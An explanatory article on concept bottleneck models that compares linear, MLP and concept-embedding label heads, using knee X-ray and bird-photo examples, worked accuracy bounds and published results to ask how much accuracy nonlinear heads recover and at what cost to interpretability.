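# Do Nonlinear Label Heads Keep Concept Bottleneck Models Interpretable?

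## What is a concept bottleneck model, and what does its label head do?

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that makes its prediction in two steps. First, the concept encoder scores the input on a set of concepts, which are properties that people can name, such as "bone spur present" in a knee X-ray. Then the label head computes the final answer, called the label, from those scores alone. Researchers build such models so that a person can see which concepts a prediction depends on and correct the ones that the model got wrong. The label head can be anything from a short weighted sum to a small neural network, and much of the disagreement about whether these models are interpretable is about that choice.

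Two research groups used this approach in 2009, before it had its current name, to recognise faces and animals from attributes that people had chosen. End-to-end networks, which predict the answer directly from the pixels, soon overtook these systems in accuracy. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) returned to the idea with modern image networks, and *CHOQOLATE* (2026), a paper on a later variant, credits Koh and colleagues with the term. They resize one layer of an ordinary network to have one unit per concept, then add a training penalty that pushes each unit towards its concept. The training data must include concept annotations, but the trained model needs only the input.

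### Grading a knee X-ray in two steps

Koh and colleagues open with a radiologist who uses a model to grade osteoarthritis in a knee. She may want to know why the model gave its grade, and whether a narrow joint space led to that grade. She may also want to enter a correction ("there is a bone spur here") and see whether the grade changes.

Their data come from the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI), which collects X-rays and clinical records of people who have the disease or are at high risk of it. The dataset has 36,369 observations from 4,172 patients, where each observation is one knee at one visit. The label is the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, a standard severity scale from 0 to 4. Koh and colleagues merged grades 0 and 1, leaving four levels, because the OAI's radiologists had recorded most of the individual findings only for participants with at least grade 2 in one knee at some point. They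 dropped eight of the 18 recorded findings because each was absent from at least 95% of the training X-rays. The remaining ten are the concepts: bone spurs at four places, sclerosis (hardened bone) at four places, and narrowing of the joint space on the inner and outer sides of the knee.

The encoder g maps the X-ray x to k concept scores, ĉ = g(x), where k is ten here. The head f maps the scores to a predicted label, ŷ = f(ĉ). The whole model is ŷ = f(g(x)), and the bottleneck is the requirement that x affect ŷ only through ĉ. In the knee model, g is ResNet-18, a standard image network, with one added layer that outputs the ten scores. Only these scores have names, and nobody claims to be able to interpret how g computes them.

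The encoder can pass its outputs to the label head in two forms. Hard concepts are 0 or 1, usually because the encoder computes a probability and rounds it. Soft concepts are the probability itself or another real-valued score. The knee model uses soft concepts because its findings vary by degree. A soft score holds more information than a yes or no, which allows leakage, where the score carries information beyond the concept it is named for.

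An intervention replaces a predicted concept value with another, usually the correct one, and recomputes the label. In the knee model, the radiologist overwrites the score for a concept such as inner joint space narrowing, and the head computes a new grade from the ten values, including the new one. Koh and colleagues note that an intervention changes a value inside the model and nothing in the patient. If swelling often accompanies arthritis without causing it, correcting a wrong swelling score can still improve the predicted grade.

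Koh and colleagues compare three ways of training the encoder and the head. In independent training, the encoder learns to predict the concepts from X-rays, while the head learns to predict the grade from the radiologists' concept values. The head then receives the encoder's imperfect scores only when the model is in use, and *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) names this mismatch as the method's weakness. Sequential training avoids the mismatch by training the encoder first and then training the head on the encoder's scores. Joint training fits both parts at once by minimising the label error plus λ times the concept error, where the developer chooses λ. When λ is near zero, the result is an ordinary network trained without regard to the concepts, and as λ grows without limit, the result approaches the sequential model. Joint training is the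 only one of the three methods in which the label error can change the concept scores.

### Three kinds of label head

A linear head adds up the concept scores, each times a fixed weight. For the knee it would be

ŷ = b + w₁ĉ₁ + w₂ĉ₂ + … + w₁₀ĉ₁₀,

with ten weights and a constant b. Koh and colleagues put all ten concepts on a common scale, so each weight gives the change in the predicted grade when one finding rises by one standard deviation. That change is the same for every patient, whatever the other nine findings are. A person can take in the whole rule by looking at ten numbers.

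An MLP head replaces the sum with a multi-layer perceptron, a small neural network that can combine concepts nonlinearly. Koh and colleagues used this head for the X-rays, and also trained a version with a linear head for comparison. Their MLP has three layers, with 50 units in each of the first two, which makes 3,050 weights, not counting constants, compared with ten for the weighted sum. No weight corresponds to a single finding, and the effect of a bone spur on the grade can depend on how narrow the joint space is. There is some reason to want this dependence, because the grades describe findings that occur together, which a weighted sum can only approximate. *Review of CNN-Based Approaches for Preprocessing, Segmentation and Classification of Knee Osteoarthritis* defines grade 2 as clear bone spurs with possible narrowing, and grade 3 as moderate spurs with definite narrowing and some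 sclerosis.

XOR is the textbook example of a rule that no linear head can express. The label is 1 when exactly one of two concepts is present and 0 when both or neither are. To fit this rule, a linear head would need each concept's weight to exceed some threshold while the sum of the two weights did not. The threshold cannot be negative, because the label must be 0 when both concepts are absent, so if each weight exceeds it, their sum does too. An MLP head can learn XOR easily.

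Some heads take a concept embedding, a learned vector, for each concept instead of a single score. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero et al., 2022) introduced the best-known version. Its encoder produces two vectors per concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", along with a probability p that the concept is present. The head receives p times the "present" vector plus (1 − p) times the "absent" one. An intervention sets p to 1 or 0, which selects one of the two vectors. If each vector has 16 entries, ten knee findings become 160 inputs. The head can be linear, as it is in that paper, but its weights then apply to unnamed vector entries.

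Koh and colleagues' other task, identifying bird species, uses a linear head. The Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset (CUB) contains 11,788 photographs of 200 species, and crowdworkers marked each photograph for 312 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. Koh and colleagues reduced these to 112 yes-or-no concepts and used a single linear layer to predict the species from the concept scores. Because that layer takes logits, which are scores before their conversion to probabilities, they intervened on a concept by setting its logit to the 95th percentile of its training values for "present" and to the 5th for "absent", rather than to 1 or 0.

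CUB has since become the standard image benchmark for these models, so the way its concepts were labelled matters. Because the crowdworkers' marks were noisy, Koh and colleagues replaced them with the majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows are marked as having black wings, for example, every crow is labelled that way. All photographs of a species therefore share one list of concept values, even for parts that a given photograph does not show. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, compared the voted labels with the original marks and found that they agree on only about 82% of image-concept pairs. They also point out that a model able to recognise the species could get all 112 concepts right by looking up that species' list.

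The vote also makes the species easier to predict from the concepts. If each species has its own list of ones and zeros, as Saralajew and colleagues describe, a head can identify the species from the true list by counting matching entries, and a count of matches is a weighted sum. So a linear head is enough in principle for the cleaned bird labels. This method doesn't work for the knee labels, because two knees with the same grade can show different findings. Koh and colleagues took both head designs from earlier high-performing models, rather than choosing them for these reasons.

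Concept bottleneck models had both kinds of head from the start, but later descriptions tend to mention only the linear one. Barbiero (2026), in *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures*, lists concept bottleneck models among the methods that "all use linear models" to combine concepts, which is not true of the X-ray model. Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026), in *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, likewise write that existing methods rely on a linear aggregation of concept scores, and they propose a nonlinear alternative because, they argue, the true relation is generally not linear. Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2026), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, are more careful, calling the head "generally a white-box model, typically a (sparse) linear layer". Sparse means that training pushes most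 weights to zero, so that each label depends on few concepts. Without sparsity, a linear head for the birds has 112 × 200 = 22,400 weights, more than anyone will read through. Debole and colleagues explain a prediction by the linear head's weights, which show how much each concept contributed, and an MLP head has no such weights.

### Two senses of interpretability

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, distinguish two properties that people often conflate under the word "interpretable". A prediction has representation interpretability if the model derives it only from units that people understand, which Debot and Marra take to be the named concepts in concept models. A model has functional interpretability if people can read the function that maps its units to the label. What counts as readable depends on the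 reader, but the usual examples are linear layers, logic rules and small decision trees.

They developed the distinction for models with a side channel, which is any path that carries information other than the named concepts to the head. Koh and colleagues had already considered adding one for cases where the concepts leave out something the label depends on, but warned that it would spoil interventions, because the side channel might carry information about the concept a person was trying to correct.

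A model can be functionally interpretable without being representation interpretable. Suppose a linear head receives the named concepts and one extra, unnamed unit. If that unit comes to encode the label directly and the head puts all its weight there, anyone can see exactly how the head arrives at the label, but the named concepts play no part. The reverse is also possible. If the extra unit holds a meaningless constant and the head is a neural network, the prediction depends only on named concepts, but nobody can read how the network combines them.

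The knee model with its MLP head belongs with the second case. Debot and Marra say that a plain concept bottleneck model is fully representation interpretable whatever head it has, though they add in a footnote that its developers must have dealt with problems such as leakage. Embedding-based models are harder to classify. Debot and Marra treat the embedding vectors as a side channel because no one has matched their contents to anything a person understands. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call the same vectors interpretable because training ties each one to its concept.

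The distinction builds on *Neural Interpretable Reasoning* (Barbiero, Marra and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a practical test under which a system is interpretable to a user who can interact with it and accurately forecast its outputs. The paper adds that the user must understand both the system's variables and the function that connects them. Checking forecasts by brute force quickly becomes infeasible, because n yes-or-no variables have 2ⁿ combinations. Ten findings would give 1,024 combinations, which a person could tabulate, but the 112 bird concepts give about 5 × 10³³. If the head is readable, a user can work out the answer for a combination she has never tried, but otherwise she has to run the model.

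The radiologist with the MLP head can check each of the ten scores against the X-ray, overwrite a wrong one and watch the grade change, but she cannot tell from the 3,050 weights what rule turns the findings into a grade. Is it enough that she understands the head's inputs, or must she also understand what the head does with them?

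## How much accuracy does a nonlinear head recover, and where does the gain come from?

A developer who gives up a readable linear head expects better predictions in return. A more flexible label head can fix only some causes of the linear model's errors, so any gain depends on what caused them.

A model can improve on a plain linear head in three ways. Its head can combine the concepts nonlinearly, it can use the extra information in soft scores (probabilities of 0.95 and 0.75 both count as "present" but still differ), or it can have a side channel. When a model does several of these at once, its accuracy doesn't show which one helped. With hard concepts and no side channel, only nonlinear combination remains, so that is the cleanest setting for measuring its effect.

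### Rules that a linear head cannot express

No linear head gets all four combinations in XOR right, but one can get three. The rule "output 1 if c₁ + c₂ is above 0.5" fails only when both concepts are present. An MLP with two hidden units gets all four:

ŷ = ReLU(c₁ + c₂) − 2 ReLU(c₁ + c₂ − 1),

where ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. With neither concept present, both terms are 0. With one present, the first term is 1 and the second is still 0. With both present, the first term is 2 and the second takes away 2, which brings the output back to 0.

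The accuracy gain depends on how often each combination of concepts occurs. If the four combinations are equally common, the MLP raises accuracy from 75% to 100%. But a linear head can classify any three of the four correctly, so it only has to get the rarest one wrong. If the rarest is both concepts together, at 2% of inputs, the linear head loses two percentage points of accuracy.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues turned XOR into a benchmark. Each input is a pair of numbers between 0 and 1, each concept records whether one of the numbers exceeds a half, and the label is the XOR of the two concepts. The concepts fully determine the label, so a plain bottleneck model can fail only because of its head. In another of their benchmarks, the label is a linear function of three hidden quantities, but the concepts record only yes-or-no facts about those quantities. Two inputs can then agree on every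 concept and still have different labels, and if the concepts are hard, no change of head can fix this.

Nonlinearity within a single concept doesn't help when concepts are hard. Neural additive models, which Barbiero lists among the few exceptions to linear heads, pass each concept through its own small network and add up the results. But a hard concept c takes only the values 0 and 1, so any function h of it equals h(0) + (h(1) − h(0))c, a constant plus a weight times the concept. On hard concepts, a neural additive model is therefore equivalent to a linear head, and an MLP head can gain only from interactions between concepts. With graded concepts, such as an angle or the width of a joint space, a nonlinear function of one concept can also help.

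### The ceiling for hard concepts

Some errors are out of reach for every head. Take any label head that receives only hard concepts. If two inputs have the same pattern of ones and zeros, the head cannot tell them apart and must treat them alike. Write P(y | c) for the share of inputs with pattern c that have label y. The head does best on pattern c by always choosing the most common label, and it is then right in a share max over y of P(y | c) of those cases. Choosing at random between labels can't do better, because that only averages the shares. Taking the average over all patterns gives the highest accuracy that any head can reach:

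ceiling = E[max over y of P(y | c)].

The pattern c is whatever the encoder outputs, mistakes included.

Suppose only two concept patterns occur. One covers 60% of inputs, and 90% of those inputs belong to one class. The other covers 40%, and 70% of those belong to another class. The accuracy ceiling for any head is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 82%. A linear head reaches it, since a weighted sum can separate any two patterns. If a black box, a network trained on the same images without a bottleneck, were 95% accurate, the 13-point gap would come entirely from information missing from the concepts, so an MLP head would recover none of it.

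The accuracy ceiling for a head on hard concepts can be very low. In one test on photographs of celebrities, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues kept six yes-or-no concepts and asked the model to choose among 256 classes. They wanted to see how models cope when the concepts are incomplete, meaning that they leave out something the label depends on. Six yes-or-no concepts have only 64 patterns, so a head on hard concepts can output at most 64 different labels. If the 256 classes were equally common, its accuracy could not exceed 64/256, or 25%.

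Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, derive a formula for the best achievable accuracy in a different setting, where the concepts are continuous and all relations are linear with Gaussian noise. The formula splits the predictive signal into parts from the named concepts, from unnamed concepts, and from the relation between the two. They see two ways to recover what the named concepts miss, and changing the shape of the head is not one of them. Developers can let information bypass the bottleneck, which makes the model less interpretable, or they can choose a better set of concepts.

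### When a linear head is already enough

XOR defeats a linear head because each label covers two patterns that lie diagonally opposite each other. If every class has a single pattern, and no two classes share one, a linear head is enough. Write c_y for the pattern of class y, and give that class the score

2 c·c_y − |c_y|²,

where c·c_y counts the concepts present both in the input and in the class pattern, and |c_y|² counts those present in the class pattern. This is a linear head. Its weight is 2 for each concept that the class has and 0 for the others, and |c_y|² is a constant for each class.

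To see why the score picks the right class, expand the squared distance between the two patterns:

|c − c_y|² = |c|² − 2 c·c_y + |c_y|².

The score therefore equals |c|² − |c − c_y|². Since |c|² is the same for every class, the highest score goes to the class whose pattern is closest to the input's. When the input matches c_y exactly, its distance from c_y is 0, and its distance from every other class's pattern is at least 1.

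With the voted bird labels, an MLP head that receives the true concepts can't be more accurate than a linear head, as long as no two species share a concept list. This may not hold for predicted concepts, because an encoder that gets a few of the 112 concepts wrong may output a list that matches no species.

A class can also cover many patterns and still suit a linear head. Suppose the concepts describe two handwritten digits, a and b, and the label is their sum. Each digit has ten yes-or-no concepts ("the first digit is 7"), exactly one of which is 1, an arrangement known as one-hot coding. A sum of 9 can come from ten different pairs. A softmax head computes one linear score per class and picks the class with the highest score. Give the sum s the score

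2s(a + b) − s² = (a + b)² − (a + b − s)².

The left-hand side is linear in the concepts because a is a weighted sum of the first digit's ten concepts, with weights from 0 to 9, and b is the same sum for the second digit. On the right-hand side, (a + b)² is the same for every s, so the score is highest when s equals a + b.

The result changes if the head has a separate yes-or-no output for each sum, which must exceed a fixed threshold t exactly when that sum is correct. The output for the sum 1 must exceed t for the pairs (0, 1) and (1, 0), so its values for those pairs add up to more than 2t. It must not exceed t for (0, 0) and (1, 1), so its values for those pairs add up to at most 2t. But both totals are the sum of the same four weights, so no set of weights works. The same argument rules out every sum from 1 to 17. This is XOR again, and a softmax head with only two classes has the same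 problem, because comparing two linear scores is the same as checking one weighted sum against a threshold. A linear head that fails at addition may therefore only need a different output layer.

### What the 2020 models lost

Claims about lost accuracy often start from Koh and colleagues' 2020 results. An ordinary network misidentified 17.5% of the test photographs of birds, compared with 24.3% for the sequential concept bottleneck model and 19.9% for the joint model. The joint model thus recovered 4.4 of the 6.8 points that the sequential model had lost, or about 65%.

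All the bird models used a linear head, so nonlinear combination cannot explain that recovery. The difference comes from the concept scores, which the label error can adjust during joint training. For the birds, Koh and colleagues weighted the concept error at only 0.01 in the training objective. The concepts were still no less accurate, with an average error of 3.1% compared with 3.4% for the sequential model. When Koh and colleagues used probabilities instead of logits as the head's input, the label error rose to 22.4%, which they suspect is because the conversion makes training harder. Part of the joint model's recovery may be leakage.

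On the knee X-rays, the bottleneck models had no accuracy loss to recover. The joint and sequential models both had a root-mean-square error of 0.418 on a grade from 0 to 3, compared with 0.441 for the ordinary network. These models had MLP heads, but Koh and colleagues found similar accuracy with a linear head, even though the grading rule depends on findings occurring together, which had seemed a good reason to use an MLP.

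A bottleneck can even help when training data are limited, because predicting ten findings and then a grade is an easier problem than predicting the grade from pixels. The sequential knee model needed only about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network. Koh and colleagues analysed a simple case in which everything is linear, with d input features, k concepts, and noise of variance σ_C² in the concepts and σ_Y² in the label. As the training set grows, the bottleneck model's excess error, divided by the ordinary model's, is at most

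((k/d) σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²).

With 10 concepts, 1,000 input features and a label ten times as noisy as the concepts, this ratio is 0.1, so the bottleneck model has at most a tenth of the excess error. As the concepts become much noisier than the label, the ratio approaches 1 and the advantage disappears.

### Linear and MLP heads on the same concepts

The clearest recent comparison comes from *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2026). Its models have one or more heads, called experts, and a selector that chooses an expert for each input. With one expert, the model is an ordinary concept bottleneck model. De Santis and colleagues used the same procedure to train versions with a linear expert and versions with an MLP expert. The heads learned from true concept values and received yes-or-no concepts as hard values, which leaves little room for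 gains from soft scores. The black-box baseline is a small neural network that predicts the label from the same pre-computed image features.

They used CUB, AWA2 (photographs of 50 kinds of animal), and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object). An automatic method supplied the concepts for CIFAR-10. They also made versions of CUB and AWA2 with most of the concepts removed. The last column below is the MLP head's gain over the linear head divided by the black box's lead over the linear head.

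| Task (number of concepts) | Linear head | MLP head | Black box | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals (85) | 97.6% | 97.5% | 97.6% | no loss |
| Animals (9) | 74.2% | 74.5% | 97.6% | 1% |
| Birds (112) | 68.6% | 70.4% | 81.7% | 14% |
| Birds (22) | 54.6% | 56.1% | 81.3% | 6% |
| CIFAR-10 (143) | 81.5% | 81.8% | 87.6% | 5% |

In these figures, a nonlinear head recovers at most 14% of the lost accuracy, which does not support the claim that it recovers most of it. The gains on CIFAR-10 and on the nine-concept animal task are within the margin of error over five training runs. De Santis and colleagues' MLPs had one hidden layer and a penalty on large weights, so a bigger or better-tuned network might do somewhat better.

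On the nine-concept animal task, though, a better network would probably not help. De Santis and colleagues also tried a head made of logical rules, which scored 74.1%, and one made of short algebraic formulas, which scored 74.4%. These two heads and the linear and MLP heads all scored within half a point of each other despite being so different, probably because the nine concepts limit how accurate any head can be. Some animals probably share all nine values with another animal, and then no head can tell them apart. The size of the MLP head fits this explanation. With all 85 concepts it has 4,250 concept inputs, or 85 for each of the 50 animals. With nine concepts it has about 335, enough for only 37 animals.

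In the full bird task, by contrast, the 112 concepts should identify the species. The encoder gets about 4.8% of the concepts wrong, or about five per photograph, and rounding gives a mistake the encoder was unsure about the same weight as a confident one. The two heads can differ only in how they handle rounded concept lists that match no species. The MLP handles these slightly better, which raises accuracy by 1.8 points, but its formula has 7.6 million elements, counting every variable, weight and operation, compared with about 67,000 for the linear head.

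Other comparisons from 2025 disagree about whether a nonlinear head helps. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), which studies the effect of wrong concept annotations, a two-layer head scored slightly lower than a linear one, at 73.5 compared with 74.3. It also scored lower in two harder settings, at 47.4 compared with 50.3 and 3.6 compared with 4.0. The paper attributes this to the more flexible head overfitting to noise in the concepts, but describes the comparison as preliminary.

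*Bayesian Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA model* (2025) reports the strongest result in favour of nonlinear heads. The task was to classify portraits by gender from five concepts proposed by GPT-5. A linear head had an AUROC (the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) of 0.893, and three nonlinear heads scored between 0.922 and 0.936. Those nonlinear heads are sums of small networks rather than ordinary MLPs. With so few concepts, an interaction between two of them can matter a great deal. But the comparison includes no black-box model, so it is unknown how much of the performance lost to the concept bottleneck the heads recovered. If the heads received graded concept scores, some of the gain may also come from detail that hard concepts would have removed.

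Nonlinearity can matter far more when the concepts are continuous and the true rule is curved. In one of De Santis and colleagues' tasks, the model predicts a pendulum's horizontal position from an image. The true formula is 8 sin θ + 10, where θ is the angle, and a straight line fits it poorly. The linear head was off by 3.04 on average and the black box by 0.14. The true formula, applied to the predicted angle, was off by only 0.24, so a nonlinear head could in principle close 97% of the gap between the linear head and the black box. The MLP head was off by 2.45, which closes 21%. Its whole formula had only about 37 elements, probably too few to trace the sine curve. A poor result for one MLP therefore doesn't prove that the concepts lack the information.

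### What a side channel recovers

The large gains in De Santis and colleagues' experiments come from adding experts. On the nine-concept animal task, going from one linear expert to two raises accuracy from 74.2% to 97.3%, close to the black-box model's 97.6%. Each expert is still a linear head on the same nine concepts, but a neural network called the selector now chooses between them. The selector takes the input itself, so it can pass on information that the concepts leave out. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that the selector is a black box, which limits what we can know about why it picks a particular expert.

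Adding even a second expert can raise the accuracy ceiling substantially. With hard concepts and M experts, the model can output up to M labels for the same concept pattern, depending on which expert the selector picks. The ceiling therefore rises from the share of the most common label to the combined share of the M most common labels, averaged over patterns. In the invented example, if the other 10% and 30% of inputs each belong to a single class, two experts with a perfect selector would reach 100%, up from 82%.

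In an arithmetic task, the selector can supply information that the heads lack. The image contains two handwritten digits with an arithmetic operator between them, and the model must predict the result. The heads receive only the two numbers, so a single expert has no information about whether to add or multiply. A linear expert is off by 8.54 on average, an MLP expert by 8.65, and the black box by 2.12. With four linear experts, the error falls to 2.74 because the selector can use the operator to choose a suitable formula.

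On the 22-concept bird task, nonlinearity improves accuracy more when the model also has a side channel. A single MLP expert beats a single linear one by 1.5 points, but two MLP experts beat two linear ones by seven points (75.4% to 68.4%). Two MLP experts recover 78% of the lost accuracy, compared with 6% for one. A claim that nonlinear heads recover most of the lost accuracy can therefore be true of a model that also has a side channel, and a developer who tests only the complete model would not see how little the MLP adds alone. Concept embedding models, which come close to black-box accuracy on these tasks, raise the same problem because they also change what the head receives.

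Another way to recover accuracy is to keep the head linear and improve the concepts. Antonio De Santis, Tong and colleagues, a separate group, do this in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026). They argue that concepts chosen in advance may not predict the label well, and that the resulting models are often significantly less accurate than black boxes once researchers control for leakage. Their method extracts features that a trained black box already uses. A language model that can read images names each feature and marks which images show it, and the named features become the concepts. A sparse linear head then predicts the label from them. Across several datasets, the resulting models were more accurate than earlier concept bottleneck models that used equally few concepts per decision.

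## How do embedding-based heads work, and which part of them cannot be read?

A Concept Embedding Model (CEM) with a linear head can solve tasks that a linear head on concept scores cannot. On the XOR benchmark of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, it reached 99.2% accuracy, compared with 51.4% for a bottleneck model that passes one soft score per concept to the head. Both heads were a single linear layer, so the difference must come from the layer's input.

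### From a photograph to a species

The version for the CUB bird photographs starts with an image network, ResNet-34, which turns the photograph into a code h of 16 numbers. From h, the model computes each concept's "present" vector c⁺ and "absent" vector c⁻, with 16 numbers each. The formula for c⁺ is

c⁺ = a(W⁺h + b⁺),

where W⁺ and b⁺ are weights and constants that belong to this concept, and a is a function that leaves positive numbers alone and shrinks negative ones. The formula for c⁻ has the same form but its own weights.

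A scoring function turns the two vectors into the concept score. It puts c⁺ and c⁻ end to end, takes a weighted sum of the resulting 32 numbers, and converts the sum to a probability p. All 112 concepts share the same 32 weights, which keeps the model small. The model then mixes the two vectors in proportion to the score:

c = p c⁺ + (1 − p) c⁻.

The model joins the 112 mixed vectors end to end into 112 × 16 = 1,792 numbers and passes them to the head. The head is one linear layer with 1,792 × 200 = 358,400 weights for the 200 species, sixteen times as many as a linear head on the concept scores would have. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this head interpretable because it is linear, and say that developers could try more complex functions.

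They train all the parts jointly, minimising the label error plus a multiple of the concept error (five times for the birds). The concept labels affect a concept's two vectors only through p, which depends on a single weighted sum of their 32 numbers. The label error can shape everything else in the vectors. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, point out that any amount of information can therefore pass from the image to the label through the vectors, as long as they still predict the concept.

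### Random interventions during training

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues prepare the model for interventions, which set p to 1 or 0, using a training method called RandInt. For every concept in every training example, there is a 0.25 probability that they replace p with the true value. On the birds, this replaces p for an average of 28 of the 112 concepts per photograph. After training, the model uses its own p unless a person intervenes.

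RandInt changes which vector the label error updates. Without it, the error updates c⁺ in proportion to p and c⁻ in proportion to 1 − p. If the model wrongly gives an absent concept a score of 0.9, the error affects the "present" vector c⁺ nine times as strongly as the "absent" vector c⁻. When RandInt sets p to 0, the error updates only c⁻, the vector that a person's correction would select.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tried several RandInt probabilities on the birds. As the probability rose, accuracy without interventions fell slightly, but accuracy after interventions improved by much more, levelling off at a probability of around 0.25. On models that pass a single score per concept to the head, RandInt helped a little on the birds but hurt on a face task whose concepts were incomplete. They explain that a single score has no spare capacity to adjust, so random corrections may only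 train the head to depend less on each concept.

Training with RandInt rewards accuracy after corrections, so the model may also learn to put more information about the label into the correct vector than into the incorrect one. Parisini and colleagues found this in CEMs trained on the bird dataset, but not in those trained on three of their other datasets.

### Accuracy on birds and faces

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared the CEM with four other models, all with a single linear layer as the head. Two of the four pass one number per concept to the head, either hard or soft. The third, a hybrid, adds enough unnamed units to match the width of the CEM. The fourth has the same architecture as the hybrid but trains without concept labels. The table gives average accuracy over five training runs.

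| Task | Hard scores | Soft scores | Hybrid | CEM | No concept labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 51.3% | 51.4% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.3% |
| Arrows | 48.0% | 48.2% | 96.7% | 97.1% | 97.6% |
| Birds (112 concepts) | 67.1% | 73.0% | 70.7% | 77.1% | 73.4% |
| Faces (6 concepts) | 24.2% | 25.1% | 30.2% | 30.6% | 26.8% |

On the bird dataset, the CEM was 3.7 points more accurate than the model without concept labels and 4.1 points more accurate than the soft-score model. The second gain is uncertain because the two models' 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly (75.9–78.1% and 70.4–76.3%).

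Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also trained a CEM on a random 28 of the 112 bird concepts, and it still reached 76.8% accuracy, almost as high as with all 112. This suggests that most of the CEM's accuracy does not depend on which concepts it has. De Santis and colleagues' single linear head, by contrast, lost 14 points when they cut the bird concepts to 22.

The face task has six concepts and 256 classes, and uses photographs from CelebA, a collection labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues built the classes from all combinations of the eight most evenly split attributes, so a model has to work out two of the eight without concepts for them. They used about 16,900 images, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, which helps to explain why even the model without concept labels reached only 26.8% accuracy. The CEM exceeded the 25% ceiling for six hard concepts, but that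 ceiling assumes equally common classes. Some are probably more common than others, which would raise it.

The arrow task, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call Dot, allows a firmer conclusion because the best accuracy possible from its concepts alone can be calculated. Each input encodes two random arrows in a plane, and the label is whether they point within 90 degrees of each other. Each arrow has one concept, which records whether it points within 90 degrees of a fixed reference direction. The two reference directions are opposite, so the concepts show which half of the plane each arrow points into. Two arrows in the same half are within 90 degrees of each other 75% of the time, and two arrows in opposite halves 25% of the time. The best guess from the true concepts is therefore right 75% of the time. The CEM reached 97.1%, so at least 22 points of its accuracy must come from information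 that the yes-or-no concepts do not contain.

### What the linear head adds up

The effect of one concept on one label follows from the mixing formula. Let w be the 16 head weights that connect this concept's vector to the label. The concept then contributes

w·(p c⁺ + (1 − p) c⁻) = w·c⁻ + p × w·(c⁺ − c⁻)

to the label's score. The right-hand side looks like one term of a linear head, a constant plus the concept score times a weight. In an ordinary linear head, though, the weight is the same for every image. Here it is w·(c⁺ − c⁻), and the model computes c⁺ and c⁻ afresh from each photograph. The constant w·c⁻ also changes from image to image.

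If c⁺ and c⁻ were the same for every image, the CEM would be an ordinary concept bottleneck model with a linear head. The head is therefore simple, and the part that cannot be read is how the vectors vary between images. A person who knows all the head's weights still cannot tell how much a black wing counts towards "crow", because that depends on the image.

The same formula gives the effect of an intervention. Setting p to 1 changes the contribution to w·c⁺, so the label's score rises by

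w·c⁺ − w·(p c⁺ + (1 − p) c⁻) = (1 − p) × w·(c⁺ − c⁻).

Suppose the vectors have two entries, the head weights are w = (1, −1), and a concept with p = 0.5 in two images is corrected to p = 1 in both. In image A, c⁺ = (2, 0) and c⁻ = (0, 1), so c⁺ − c⁻ = (2, −1) and the label's score rises by 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. In image B, c⁺ = (0, 1) and c⁻ = (1, 0), so c⁺ − c⁻ = (−1, 1) and the score changes by 0.5 × (−2) = −1. The same correction therefore raises the label's score in one image and lowers it in the other.

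After the correction, both images have a concept score of 1, but their label scores are 2 and −1. If the head answers "yes" when the label score is above 0, it gives the two images opposite answers. Concept training does not rule out such a pair. For example, a scoring function with the weights (1, 2, −1, −1) and the constant −1 gives both images a weighted sum of 0, which converts to a probability of 0.5.

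This variation is also what lets a linear head solve XOR. The rule can be written as

y = c₂ + c₁ × (1 − 2c₂),

so the first concept needs a weight of +1 when the second is absent and −1 when it is present. No fixed weight can do this. In a CEM, the first concept's vectors can carry information about the second concept, which makes the weight switch sign as required.

Papers describe the CEM's head differently. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) says it is usually a linear layer, while Barbiero lists the CEM among the methods that don't use a linear model from concepts to label. Both are right, because the head is linear in the vector entries but its weight on each concept depends on the image. Debot and Marra describe the head as a neural network and conclude that the CEM is not functionally interpretable. Their description and conclusion fit the version they built,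 whose head has three layers with ReLU and then an output layer, but the original head is one linear layer.

For a single photograph, a person could calculate all 112 of the weights w·(c⁺ − c⁻) and see how much each concept contributed to the species score, which would explain that one prediction. But the sum also includes the 112 constants w·c⁻, which depend on the image and not on any concept score. The person also could not use the weights for one photograph to predict what the model will do with the next one.

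### Are the concept scores the explanation?

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues argue that the CEM explains its predictions as an ordinary concept bottleneck model does, through the list of concept probabilities. They say that training ties the CEM's vectors to named concepts, while the hybrid model has extra units that belong to no concept and barely responds to interventions. They write that all the information from the input flows through the concepts in a CEM.

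They support this with a concept alignment score, which groups images whose vectors for a concept are similar and measures how consistently the concept is present or absent within each group. On the faces, the CEM scored 79.5, compared with 75.6 for the soft-score model and 71.7 for the network without concept labels. On the birds, the CEM scored 86.1, but the network without concept labels scored 82.1, higher than either model with single scores. They suggest this is because many bird concepts occur only in certain species, so a network that separates species also separates the concepts. A high score on the birds may therefore show only that the vectors encode the species.

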